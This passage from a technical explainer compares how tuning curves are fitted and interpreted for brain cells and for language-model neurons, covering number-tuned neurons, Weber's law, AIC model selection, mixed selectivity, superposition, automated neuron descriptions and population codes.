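| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17% and 40% | 0.60 and 0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13% and 27% | 0.68 and 0.59 |
| Gemma | 2 | 23% and 0% | 0.69 and 0.51 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

These percentages are rough, since 10% of 30 is three neurons and the cut-off of 0.15 is arbitrary. Model family doesn't fully explain the differences, because the smaller Gemma model had bell-shaped curves among its top 30 neurons and the larger one had none. The Qwen models, unlike most of the others, had no instruction training, but Phi-4 had none either, and its share was 27%. The count also leaves out troughs, although whether a gated neuron has a peak or a trough is partly arbitrary.

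The test with number words was meant to distinguish neurons that respond to quantity from neurons that detect particular digits. In one clear case, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a peak near 18 for both digits and words, and the two curves correlated at 0.96. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, 73 to 83% of the bells had a correlation above 0.5. But random neurons averaged 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement is not specific to bells. The bells' margin over random neurons was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B. Even this baseline may be too low, because a random neuron usually depends only weakly on the number, and differences between the formats can obscure its tuning. Sloping neurons with equally strong tuning would make a stricter comparison.

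### One sentence and 40 numbers

The quadratic ranking favours broad humps, although Wu and colleagues call it "shape-agnostic". Over the numbers 1 to 40, a quadratic explains about 89% of the variance of a Gaussian curve centred on 20 with σ = 8, but only 39% with σ = 3. It explains very little of a wave with a period of 10, so the ranking would also miss most neurons that respond to the last digit. The experiment therefore can't show how common bells and slopes are relative to narrow peaks or waves.

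Using a single sentence also removes the scatter that other sentences would add, so the number would probably explain less of a neuron's variance in varied text. The drop could be large. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations. The probes had an R² above 0.998 on artificial prompts but 0.51 on text from scientific papers, where numbers play many different roles. These probes read many neurons at once, and a single neuron could do better or worse.

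### Weber's law in transformers

Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person or animal can notice is proportional to the size of the thing judged. If someone can barely tell 10 dots from 12, they should barely be able to tell 100 from 120. A logarithmic scale has this property because equal ratios are equal distances on it.

Wu and colleagues derive a reason to expect such a scale in a language model. Suppose the model represents n by a single coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1 and reads it with the same small error everywhere. It can then separate neighbouring numbers best where φ rises steeply. If n occurs with frequency p(n), the best φ maximises

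∫ p(n) ln φ′(n) dn

while its total rise stays fixed at 1. The solution is φ′(n) ∝ p(n), so φ should be steepest where numbers are most common. If frequency falls as 1/n, as it roughly does in text, φ(n) is proportional to ln n. This coordinate always rises with n, but the argument concerns the coordinate and not individual neurons. A group of neurons with single peaks could represent it too.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, using whole residual stream vectors instead of single neurons. For each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, Cacioli averaged the vectors over five sentences, then measured the 325 distances between pairs of averages. Cacioli compared three formulas for predicting these distances, based on the difference between the two numbers, between their logarithms,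 or between their powers n^β.

The logarithm fit better than the straight line in all 16 of the later layers in both models. In Llama's best layers, the logarithm's R² was 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the straight line. A power law is harder to rule out. When β is close to zero, n^β is approximately 1 + β ln n, so the power formula includes the logarithmic one as a limiting case. The fitted β was about 0.01, which makes the two almost identical. Cacioli accepts that any smooth compression would give similar results.

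The models' answers followed Weber's law less consistently. Cacioli asked the models which of two differently written quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio, with a threshold of about 20%, though the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. The layers with the clearest logarithmic scale also had little influence on the answers. Pushing Llama's activations along a direction for magnitude changed its choices about four times as much as random directions did in layer 5, but only 1.2 times as much in layer 23, where the logarithm matched the distances best.

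In a follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) added a fixed amount to the logarithmic distance whenever one number had more digits than the other. In all six models tested, this formula ranked the distances more accurately than the logarithm alone in every layer of the main analysis. For numbers from 4 to 20, the average gain in rank correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09. For numbers from 70 to 130, it was 0.16 to 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models. When Cacioli put the boundary at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, the gain was at most 0.04 in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

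Between 70 and 130, the added amount is larger than any of the logarithmic distances, so the new formula mainly separates numbers below 100 from numbers of 100 or more. The logarithm fit best in the first comparison because none of the other formulas included a jump.

### How to compare forms fairly

A form with more parameters nearly always fits the same data more closely, so researchers usually add a penalty. The most common score is the Akaike information criterion:

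AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve. Lower scores are better. If the noise is Gaussian and its size is unknown, −2 ln L equals n ln(SSE/n) plus a constant, where SSE is the sum of squared errors over n measurements.

For the lopsided orientation cell, SSE is 31.4 for the cosine and 15.1 for the Gaussian. Counting the size of the noise as a parameter, k is 4 for the cosine and 5 for the Gaussian, so

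cosine: 8 ln(31.4/8) + 8 = 18.9
Gaussian: 8 ln(15.1/8) + 10 = 15.1

The Gaussian's AIC is lower by about 4. But some statisticians recommend a corrected version for small samples, AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). This adds 13.3 for the cosine and 30 for the Gaussian, so the cosine's AICc is lower by about 13. Eight averages are too few to tell which curve fits better, and a researcher should go back to the individual trials.

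The recordings of Helmer and colleagues showed a similar reversal. Under AIC, sums of sines and cosines were best for at least 72% of cells in every condition, and Gaussians for at most 15%. The longest sum, with nine parameters, won most often. Under AICc, the winner always had four or five parameters.

Both scores assume that the errors are independent. If a language model's activations change smoothly from one number to the next, the errors are not independent, and the penalty is too weak.

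Held-out likelihood can compare forms without counting parameters. The researcher fits each form and the spread of its noise model to part of the data, then sums ln P(r | x) over the rest. A large error lowers this sum more when the fitted spread is small. In a language model, it makes sense to hold out whole sentence templates and treat each template as one observation. If one form predicts better on only 11 of 20 templates, the data don't distinguish the two forms.

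Forms that agree within the fitted range may differ widely outside it. Suppose a logarithmic curve, ln n, and a curve based on the cube root of n have the same values at 10 and 40. They differ by at most 3% between those numbers, but at 1,000 the logarithmic curve has reached 6.9 and the cube-root curve 10.9. The same can happen with peaked curves. For the Llama neuron with a peak near 18, a Gaussian predicts that the activation stays at baseline for larger numbers, while a wave with a period of 40 predicts new peaks near 58 and 98. Wu and colleagues stopped at 40, so their data can't distinguish these two. A failed prediction beyond 99 wouldn't necessarily mean that a form is wrong for smaller numbers, because the jump that Cacioli found at three digits could cause the failure.

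Researchers can also test their selection procedure by simulating data from each candidate form and checking whether the procedure picks that form. When Helmer and colleagues simulated cells with Gaussian curves, AIC still selected the nine-parameter sum of waves most often, so that function's success on the real cells was weak evidence that their curves were sums of waves. A comparison among seven-parameter functions was more informative. The sum of waves did worse on the simulated Gaussian cells than on the real ones, which suggests that the real curves do depart from Gaussians.

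Often several forms will remain. Helmer and colleagues treat any function within one AIC unit of the best as equally good. A difference of Δ corresponds to a relative likelihood of exp(−Δ/2), so a function one unit worse is 0.61 times as likely as the best. A researcher can then list every remaining form and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. For the lopsided cell, that conclusion is a preferred orientation somewhere between 45° and 60°. For the cells of Nieder and Miller, it is a compressed scale that may be logarithmic or a power law.

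## What does a curve show when a neuron responds to several variables?

Suppose a cell in a monkey's brain fires when the monkey sees an object that is either blue or a square, but not both. It fires for a blue diamond or a green square and stays silent for a blue square or a green diamond. The firing rates below are invented.

| | Square | Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 10 | 5 |
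| Green | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Colour and shape together predict the cell's response exactly, but the tuning curve for each is flat. A researcher who studied either variable alone would conclude that the cell does not respond to it, and neither more trials nor a better functional form would correct that conclusion.

The curves are flat only because all four objects appear equally often. If 80% of the objects were squares, the average for blue would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the average for green would be 8, so the cell would seem to prefer green. If only 20% were squares, it would seem to prefer blue. In general, when a response depends on x and on another variable z, the curve over x is

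f(x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · r(x, z)

Here r(x, z) is the mean response to the pair, and p(z | x) is how often z accompanies x. The choice of stimuli or text determines the weights p(z | x), so a different choice can change the curve even if the neuron stays the same.

### Variables that add and variables that interact

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables. If the variables simply add, changing z moves the whole curve over x up or down without changing its shape. If they interact, the shape changes too. For two yes-or-no variables, a regression can tell these cases apart:

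r = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + noise

Let A be 1 for blue and 0 for green, and let B be 1 for a square and 0 for a diamond. If the variables only add, β₃ is zero. For the invented cell,

β₃ = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −20

To test whether β₃ differs from zero, the researcher fits the regression with and without the AB term and compares the sums of squared errors over n trials:

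F = (SSE_without − SSE_with) / [SSE_with / (n − 4)]

With equal numbers of trials for the four objects, the estimate of β₃ has four times the variance of the estimated average effect of colour, so measuring the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many trials.

Whether variables interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose the four rates are 2, 4, 6 and 12, with 12 for the blue square. β₃ is then 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4, so the variables interact in their effect on the rate. But one condition doubles the rate and the other triples it, so their effects on the logarithm of the rate add.

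A significant interaction doesn't show that a neuron has a special role in a task. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks of 1,000 neurons in a choice task, and about 99.9% of these neurons had a significant interaction at the 5% level.

### What mixing makes possible

*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. One neuron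 responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D, and only when they followed C in the recall task.

Rigotti and colleagues then removed each neuron's ordinary tuning to the task by adding noise that made its average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Every neuron now had a flat curve for the task, like the invented cell's curve for colour. A linear classifier could still decode which task the monkey was doing from the whole population, and its accuracy rose from chance as the trial went on.

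To see why interactions help a classifier, suppose one neuron responds only to blue and another responds only to squares. If we plot one neuron's firing rate against the other's, the four objects (blue square, blue diamond, green square and green diamond) fall at the corners of a square. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into two labelled groups. A downstream neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold can distinguish the groups only if a straight line separates them, which is possible for 14 of the 16 sortings. The other two sortings both put the blue diamond and green square in one group and the blue square and green diamond in the other.

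A third neuron that adds the responses of the other two doesn't make any more sortings separable, because the four points still lie in a plane. But a third neuron that fires only for blue squares moves one point out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the groups in all 16 sortings.

The 24 conditions can be sorted into two groups in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways. If the variables' effects only added, eight numbers would determine a neuron's responses to all 24 conditions: a constant, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task. The population's activity could then have at most eight dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues estimated fewer than eight dimensions for simulated neurons that each encoded one variable, and close to the maximum of 24 for the real neurons. They reached the higher estimate by adding artificial neurons, which they made by swapping the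 object labels in real recordings.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, although a classifier could still identify both objects. The drop came from the interacting part of the responses. This fits the idea that the monkeys need these interactions to respond correctly, but a lapse in attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

The dimensionality of prefrontal activity can also change with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, dimensionality fell as monkeys learned a single task in which colour and shape jointly predicted a reward, by the same exactly-one rule that the invented cell follows.

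### Choosing variables by prediction

The gridness score and similar measures look for one expected shape in a tuning curve. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, instead asked which variables help to predict a cell's spikes. They recorded 794 cells while 14 mice looked for food in open boxes, and modelled each cell as

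rate = exp[c + P(position) + H(head direction) + S(speed) + T(theta phase)]

Theta is a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, and its phase is the point reached in the current cycle. None of the four functions has an assumed shape. P is a list of 400 separate values, one for each patch of floor, and the others are lists of 10 or 18 values.

Hardcastle and colleagues started with the best single variable and added another only if it significantly improved predictions of held-out spikes. This method classified 71% of the cells as encoding position, direction or speed, and 37% as encoding more than one of them. Scores based on the shapes of tuning curves classified only 42% of the same cells as encoding any of these variables, and 7% as encoding more than one. The scores missed, for example, cells with two preferred directions and cells that fired less as the mouse sped up.

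The model can also miss tuning. Its terms add inside the exponential, so a change in head direction can scale a cell's whole position map up or down but can't change the map's shape. Suppose a cell fires in the east half of the box when the mouse faces north and in the west half when it faces south. If the mouse spends equal time in each combination of half and direction, the cell's curves for both variables are flat, and the fitted model would show no tuning.

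Hardcastle and colleagues decoded position from mixed cells with an average error of 2.4 cm, compared with 4.5 cm from the same number of single-variable cells. For head direction, the errors were 15° with mixed cells and 30° with single-variable cells. But the single-variable group includes cells that encode only speed or only direction, which are no use for decoding position, so much of the advantage may come from the mixed group having more position-tuned cells.

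### Are there distinct kinds of cell?

The same data also contain evidence of neurons that encode only one variable. Of the 86 grid cells that the model classified as encoding position, 58% encoded no other navigational variable. Grid cells were less likely to encode several variables than other position-tuned cells. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports prefrontal neurons selective only for a number, only for its place in a sequence or only for the monkey's decision, alongside neurons with mixed selectivity. These single-variable labels are provisional, because weak tuning to a second variable may not reach significance in a short recording.

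Even if most neurons respond to several variables, they could still fall into distinct types, each responding to its own mixture of them. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such types among more than 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions in the International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide mouse recordings. All the neurons were recorded during the same task. This avoids a problem with earlier comparisons, which often came from different animals doing different things.

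They found clear groups mainly in primary sensory areas, such as the region that first receives visual signals. Elsewhere, responses were diverse and neurons rarely responded alike. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* quotes Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, saying that specialised neurons exist but "they are the exceptions". They could still identify a neuron's region from its responses with surprising accuracy, so regions differ even where their neurons don't form clear groups. These results come from one task, and neurons that look like generalists in it might separate into groups in another.

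### The variable left out

A neuron can also appear tuned to a variable that has no effect on it. Suppose a head-direction cell fires 20 spikes per second when a rat faces north and 2 otherwise, wherever the rat is. In the middle of the box, the rat faces all four directions equally often, so the cell's average rate there is 6.5. Along the east and west walls, the rat mostly runs north or south, and the average is about 11. Along the other two walls, it mostly runs east or west, and the average is about 2. The rate map would therefore make the cell appear tuned to position, with the highest rates along the east and west walls.

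Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the true relationship is r = β₁x + β₂z + noise and a researcher fits a line using x alone, the expected slope is

β₁ + β₂ · Cov(x, z) / Var(x)

The second term is zero if z has no effect or doesn't vary with x. In the example, β₁ is zero, so the whole apparent effect comes from the second term.

Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, found that head-direction cells carried spurious spatial information because the walls restricted how the animals could move. Cells in one area, the postsubiculum, also carried genuine spatial information. A map of position alone could not have separated the genuine information from the spurious.

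The same problem can arise in text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on any number in a date and zero on other numbers. If 30% of the numbers from 1 to 31 in a collection of text belong to dates, but only 2% of larger numbers do, the neuron's curve drops from 1.5 to 0.1 after 31. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron is tuned to small numbers. Putting every number into every sentence template would remove the drop, because each number would then appear in the same mixture of contexts. However, some of the resulting prompts would be odd, such as "on 57 March", and may not activate the neuron as ordinary dates do.

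If x and z interact, balancing the contexts removes the bias but still leaves an average over different curves. Hardcastle and colleagues found such an interaction when they compared periods of slow and fast running, matched for spike count and for how well the mice had covered the box. Among 234 cells with consistent results, 177 encoded position or head direction at low speeds and 223 did at high speeds. The curves mostly kept their shape but were taller at high speeds. A curve from the whole session would therefore overstate these cells' tuning when the mouse is slow and understate it when the mouse is fast.

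### Predictive models where simple curves fail

For many cells in the visual cortex, researchers don't know which variables to put on the axes. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) explain that a short formula for a patch of stripes with a certain angle and spacing is a good description of neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex. No comparable formula exists for V4, a later visual area where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

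Researchers now often train an artificial network, called a digital twin, to predict each neuron's responses to natural images. Traditional experiments show a neuron hundreds or thousands of stimuli, while Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million images through their twins. The larger range matters because some neurons that seemed to have no clear preference showed one when researchers tested more varied images.

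A twin can predict a neuron's responses without revealing what the neuron responds to, since the twin is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. Searching more than a million images may also turn up quirks of the twin that the real neuron doesn't share. Researchers studying a language model don't need a twin, because they can run the model itself on as much text as they like, but they still have to describe what they find.

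### Polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons in language models resemble the brain's mixed cells, but the usual examples are stranger. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows one that activates on six unrelated short phrases. Every trial in Rigotti's experiment had a first object, a second object and a task, whereas most of the things a neuron might respond to in text are absent most of the time.

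That rarity is central to the proposed cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a recognisable property of the input. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2)

When only the feature with direction (1, 0) is present, a unit that reads along that direction gets 1, and units that read along the other two features' directions get −½. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the network recovers the right answer. When two features are present together, each reads as only ½, so the arrangement works well if the features rarely occur at the same time. But the individual coordinates are polysemantic. The second coordinate, for instance, is positive for one feature and negative for another.

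Gurnee and colleagues looked for features in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) by training classifiers that could use only a few neurons. In early layers, many features needed a combination of polysemantic neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is in French. They caution that nobody can yet prove that a neuron responds to only one thing.

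A polysemantic neuron can have a clean tuning curve. If a neuron responds to numbers near 20 and also to a phrase from legal contracts, a curve measured only on numbers will show a single peak near 20. The curve would correctly predict the neuron's activation on numbers, but numbers might account for only a tenth of its total activation in ordinary text. That share is worth reporting alongside the fit, and researchers can calculate it by running the model on varied text.

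### Two signs in one neuron

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, with Swish applied to the gate's reading, so variables that affect different readings interact. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while its other input weights detect "review" as a likely next token. When the gate is open, the activation is strongly positive if the residual stream points towards "review" and strongly negative if it points away. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

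Suppose a neuron's gate reading peaks at 6 for the number 20, and its other reading is +1 in sentences about prices and −1 in sentences about ages. Multiplying the two readings gives an activation at 20 of about 6 in sentences about prices and −6 in sentences about ages. An ordinary tuning curve averages these two responses. The curve is flat if both kinds of sentence are equally common, has a peak of 2.4 at 20 if 70% of the sentences are about prices, and has a trough of −2.4 there if 30% are.

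The remedy is to split the activation r into two non-negative parts, r⁺ = max(r, 0) and r⁻ = max(−r, 0), and fit a curve to each. In the 70% case, r⁺ averages 4.2 at 20 and r⁻ averages 1.8. Both curves have a peak, and the difference between them at 20 is 2.4, the value of the ordinary curve there. Shabalin and Piotrowski split the activations of their Gemma neurons this way before looking for tuning to the character count.

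Splitting by sign doesn't always separate the cases completely. Swish is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.3. If the gate reading is −1.3 and the other reading is −10, the activation is +2.8, so r⁺ includes some tokens on which both readings are negative. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these small negative values matter. For such neurons, it makes sense to sort tokens by the signs of both readings, which gives four groups instead of two.

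### How the text changes a neuron's apparent meaning

The choice of text can also change what a neuron seems to detect. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that detects politicians. If the data contain only names, some of politicians and some of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron. A neuron that responds to any person will also look like a politician neuron if the data contain politicians' names and random words.

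In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) identified two neurons that were active on JavaScript in a large mixed collection of text. They then used each neuron to pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. One neuron had an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected, and 1 is perfect.) The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming in general.

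Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, discuss a related limit called the "interpretability illusion", citing Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021). The data limit which concepts a researcher can find, so a neuron's description may omit concepts missing from the chosen text.

### How much does a one-sentence description predict?

Researchers can describe a neuron in words without choosing a variable in advance. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, based on passages that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Each description's score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

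Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a correlation of at least 0.8 between their predicted and actual activations. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average correlation of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Predictions can account for 64% of the variance in activations at a correlation of 0.8, and about 2% at 0.147.

Polysemantic neurons are only one possible reason for the low scores. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, so the scores were low partly because of the model writing the descriptions. GPT-4 may also have predicted activations wrongly even when a description was good. OpenAI also notes that some neurons may behave in ways that no short description can capture.

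Even a description with a high score can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions more strictly by checking whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

Later results are hard to compare with the 2023 scores. Feldhus and Kopf's November 2025 survey lists ten further studies that used the same kind of correlation, but on different models and often on learned features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which is part of this later work, also proposed new ways to score descriptions. Some of the newer tests only measure whether a description can be used to distinguish activating passages from others. That is easier than predicting how strong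 each activation will be, so a higher score on such a test needn't mean a better description. The survey still uses the 2023 figures to show how low correlation scores tend to be.

Descriptions of brain cells can look far more successful, but they are tested differently. Lad and colleagues had a language model describe each V4 neuron from captions of the 15 images that its twin responded to most, and an image generator then made new pictures from the description. For 96% of neurons, these pictures drove the twin's response above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. This tests whether a description captures what excites a neuron most. OpenAI's test requires predicting the activation at every token, including the weak and middling ones, as a tuning curve does. A description such as "curved orange shapes" could pass the V4 test and still predict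 little about the response to an ordinary photograph.

### A selective minority in larger models

If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, we might expect larger models to have fewer polysemantic ones. Dravid and colleagues studied this in language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same 10 million tokens and looked for neurons that were each other's best match by the correlation of their activations, which they call Rosetta neurons. Of the two JavaScript neurons, only the accurate one was a Rosetta neuron.

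The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

To explain the pattern, Dravid and colleagues treat a network with N neurons as dividing a limited budget among features ranked by importance. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates the feature of rank r. The network maximises

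Σ w_r ln(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant and the importance w_r falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Because of the logarithm, making a clean feature still cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and zero for all other features

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than N itself. An exponent 1/β of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β between 2 and about 1.4. As the network grows, features that already had a neuron become cleaner, and the number of features left in superposition also grows. Dravid and colleagues assume that training finds this solution rather than deriving it from how networks learn.

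Their measurements agree with the prediction. As models grew, the average selectivity of Rosetta neurons rose, while that of other neurons stayed near zero. A single tuning curve or description might then fit more neurons in a larger model, but a smaller share of the total. OpenAI's scores also fell as the model under study got larger. However, the selectivity measure for language models is based on output weights, so a neuron counts as selective if it strongly affects only a few possible next tokens. Such a neuron could still activate in many unrelated contexts, so the result is only indirect evidence about the neurons' tuning curves.

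## Should curves be fitted to neurons, learned features or whole populations?

A single brain cell is usually a poor guide to the variable it is tuned to. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, trained monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it. They studied 323 cells in the motor cortex that were active during the task. The firing of 241 of them varied in an orderly way with the direction of movement, and a cosine described about three-quarters of those:

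r(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θpref)

This curve is very broad. When a movement is 60° away from the preferred direction, the firing rate has dropped by only a quarter of its full range, and the rate is the same whichever side the movement is on. Yet the monkeys reached accurately. Since the cells preferred different directions and their curves overlapped, Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that many cells specify a movement jointly, an arrangement neuroscientists call a population code.

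Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) then showed how such a code could work, using reaches in three dimensions. The cosine fitted 224 of their 282 cells. They drew each of these 224 cells as an arrow along its preferred direction, with length r − b, and reversed the arrow if the cell fired less than b. The sum of the arrows, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction the arm moved.

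An example with three noiseless cells shows why. Suppose they prefer 0°, 120° and 240°, k is 1, and the arm moves at 50°. The arrows have lengths cos 50° = 0.64, cos 70° = 0.34 and cos 190° = −0.98. Their sum points at exactly 50°, although no cell prefers that direction. Real cells are noisy, so we need more of them, but independent errors partly cancel in the sum.

### Information on the slopes

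Fisher information measures how precisely a population could specify x. For independent cells with Poisson spike counts, it is

J(x) = Σ f_i′(x)² / f_i(x)

Here f_i(x) is the expected count of cell i, which equals the variance if the count is Poisson, and f_i′(x) is the slope of the cell's tuning curve. No unbiased estimate of x can have a standard deviation below 1/√J.

The table applies this to the example cell from the section on orientation tuning, using the Gaussian fitted there and a one-second window.

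| Distance from the preferred orientation | Expected count | Slope, per degree | Information, per square degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 14.4 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 20° | 11.1 | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| 30° | 7.4 | 0.34 | 0.015 |
| 40° | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.010 |
| 50° | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

As in Butts and Goldman's low-noise example, the cell is most informative on the slope of its curve, about 28° from the peak. This is slightly beyond the steepest point because lower counts vary less. Even there, an estimate from this cell alone would have a standard deviation of at least 8°. A hundred such cells with evenly spaced preferences have a J of about 0.53 at every orientation, which lowers the limit to 1.4° without narrowing any cell's curve.

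Narrower tuning curves don't always give a population more information about a stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that for one variable, doubling the width of every curve makes twice as many cells respond to a given stimulus but halves their slopes. With a fixed amount of noise, each cell then contributes a quarter as much information, so the total halves. For two variables, such as position on a floor, four times as many cells respond, so the total stays the same. By the same reasoning, broad curves are better for three variables.

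Fisher information only measures how well a response distinguishes small changes in the stimulus. The example cell has an expected count of 7.4 both 30° above and 30° below its preferred orientation, and J does not reflect this ambiguity. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons whose joint response traces a line as the stimulus changes, then folded the line back on itself without changing its length. The Fisher information stayed the same, but stimuli on the two sides of the fold became easy to confuse.

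### Shared noise, and no noise

The sum over cells also assumes that their noise is independent. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and Σ is the same at every x, the formula becomes

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ is the list of slopes. Take two cells with noise of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both slopes are 1, J is 1.33, compared with 2 for independent noise. If one slope is 1 and the other is −1, J is 4, because subtracting one count from the other removes much of the shared noise and keeps the signal.

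Shared noise can limit how much information a whole population carries about x. For N cells with equal slopes of 1 and a correlation of ρ between every pair, J = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, J is 9.2 for a hundred cells and just under 10 for a million. Real cells have different slopes, so the limit depends on how closely the shared noise resembles the effect of a change in x on the cells' responses.

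The Poisson formula has no direct meaning in a transformer. A transformer has no internal noise, so the variance is zero and any nonzero slope would give infinite information. The mean activation can't replace the variance, because a gated neuron's mean can be negative, which would make its information negative.

A researcher can treat variation across texts as noise and use the formula with Σ to calculate how well a linear probe could separate neighbouring values of x in those texts. But one sentence affects thousands of neurons together, so this variation is far from independent across neurons, and adding up their contributions separately could badly overstate the total. Later layers also have access to the rest of the sentence, so they may be able to account for some of the variation that counts as noise for a probe for x.

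### Different curves, same geometry

If we plot each neuron's mean response on its own axis, each value of x gives one point. The distances between all pairs of points are the population's geometry. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, these distances determine how well any decoder could tell two values of x apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning curves determine the geometry, but many different sets of curves produce the same geometry.

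A sine and a cosine make the simplest example. If two neurons have the curves cos x and sin x, measured from their mean rates, the points lie on a circle. The squared distance between the points for x and y is

(cos x − cos y)² + (sin x − sin y)² = 2 − 2 cos(x − y)

Now rotate the circle by an angle α. The new curves are

cos α cos x − sin α sin x = cos(x + α)
sin α cos x + cos α sin x = sin(x + α)

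Both peaks have moved by α, but every distance is the same, so the geometry contains no information about which values the two neurons prefer.

With more neurons, a rotation can change the shapes of the curves too. Suppose a population includes neurons with the curves cos x and cos 2x. Rotating these two axes by 45° replaces them with

(cos x + cos 2x)/√2 and (cos x − cos 2x)/√2

A researcher would describe the original neurons' tuning curves as waves with periods of 360° and 180°. One of the new neurons has a tall peak at 0° and a low one at 180°, and the other has equal peaks at about 76° and −76°. No measurement of distances could distinguish the two pairs. The dispute over whether arithmetic neurons follow waves or simple rules is partly about the shapes of individual curves, so settling it requires data from individual neurons.

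Performance on a task may not determine the curves either. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (2006) considers motor responses that are weighted sums of sensory cells' responses. Any invertible mixing of the cells leaves the output unchanged if the weights undo it, so singling out one set of curves requires a further constraint. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* (2025) gives an example from the motor cortex. In groups of 300 simulated neurons, cells whose tuning changed only in height came closest to the recorded geometry, but an even mixture of three kinds of tuning also reproduced it.

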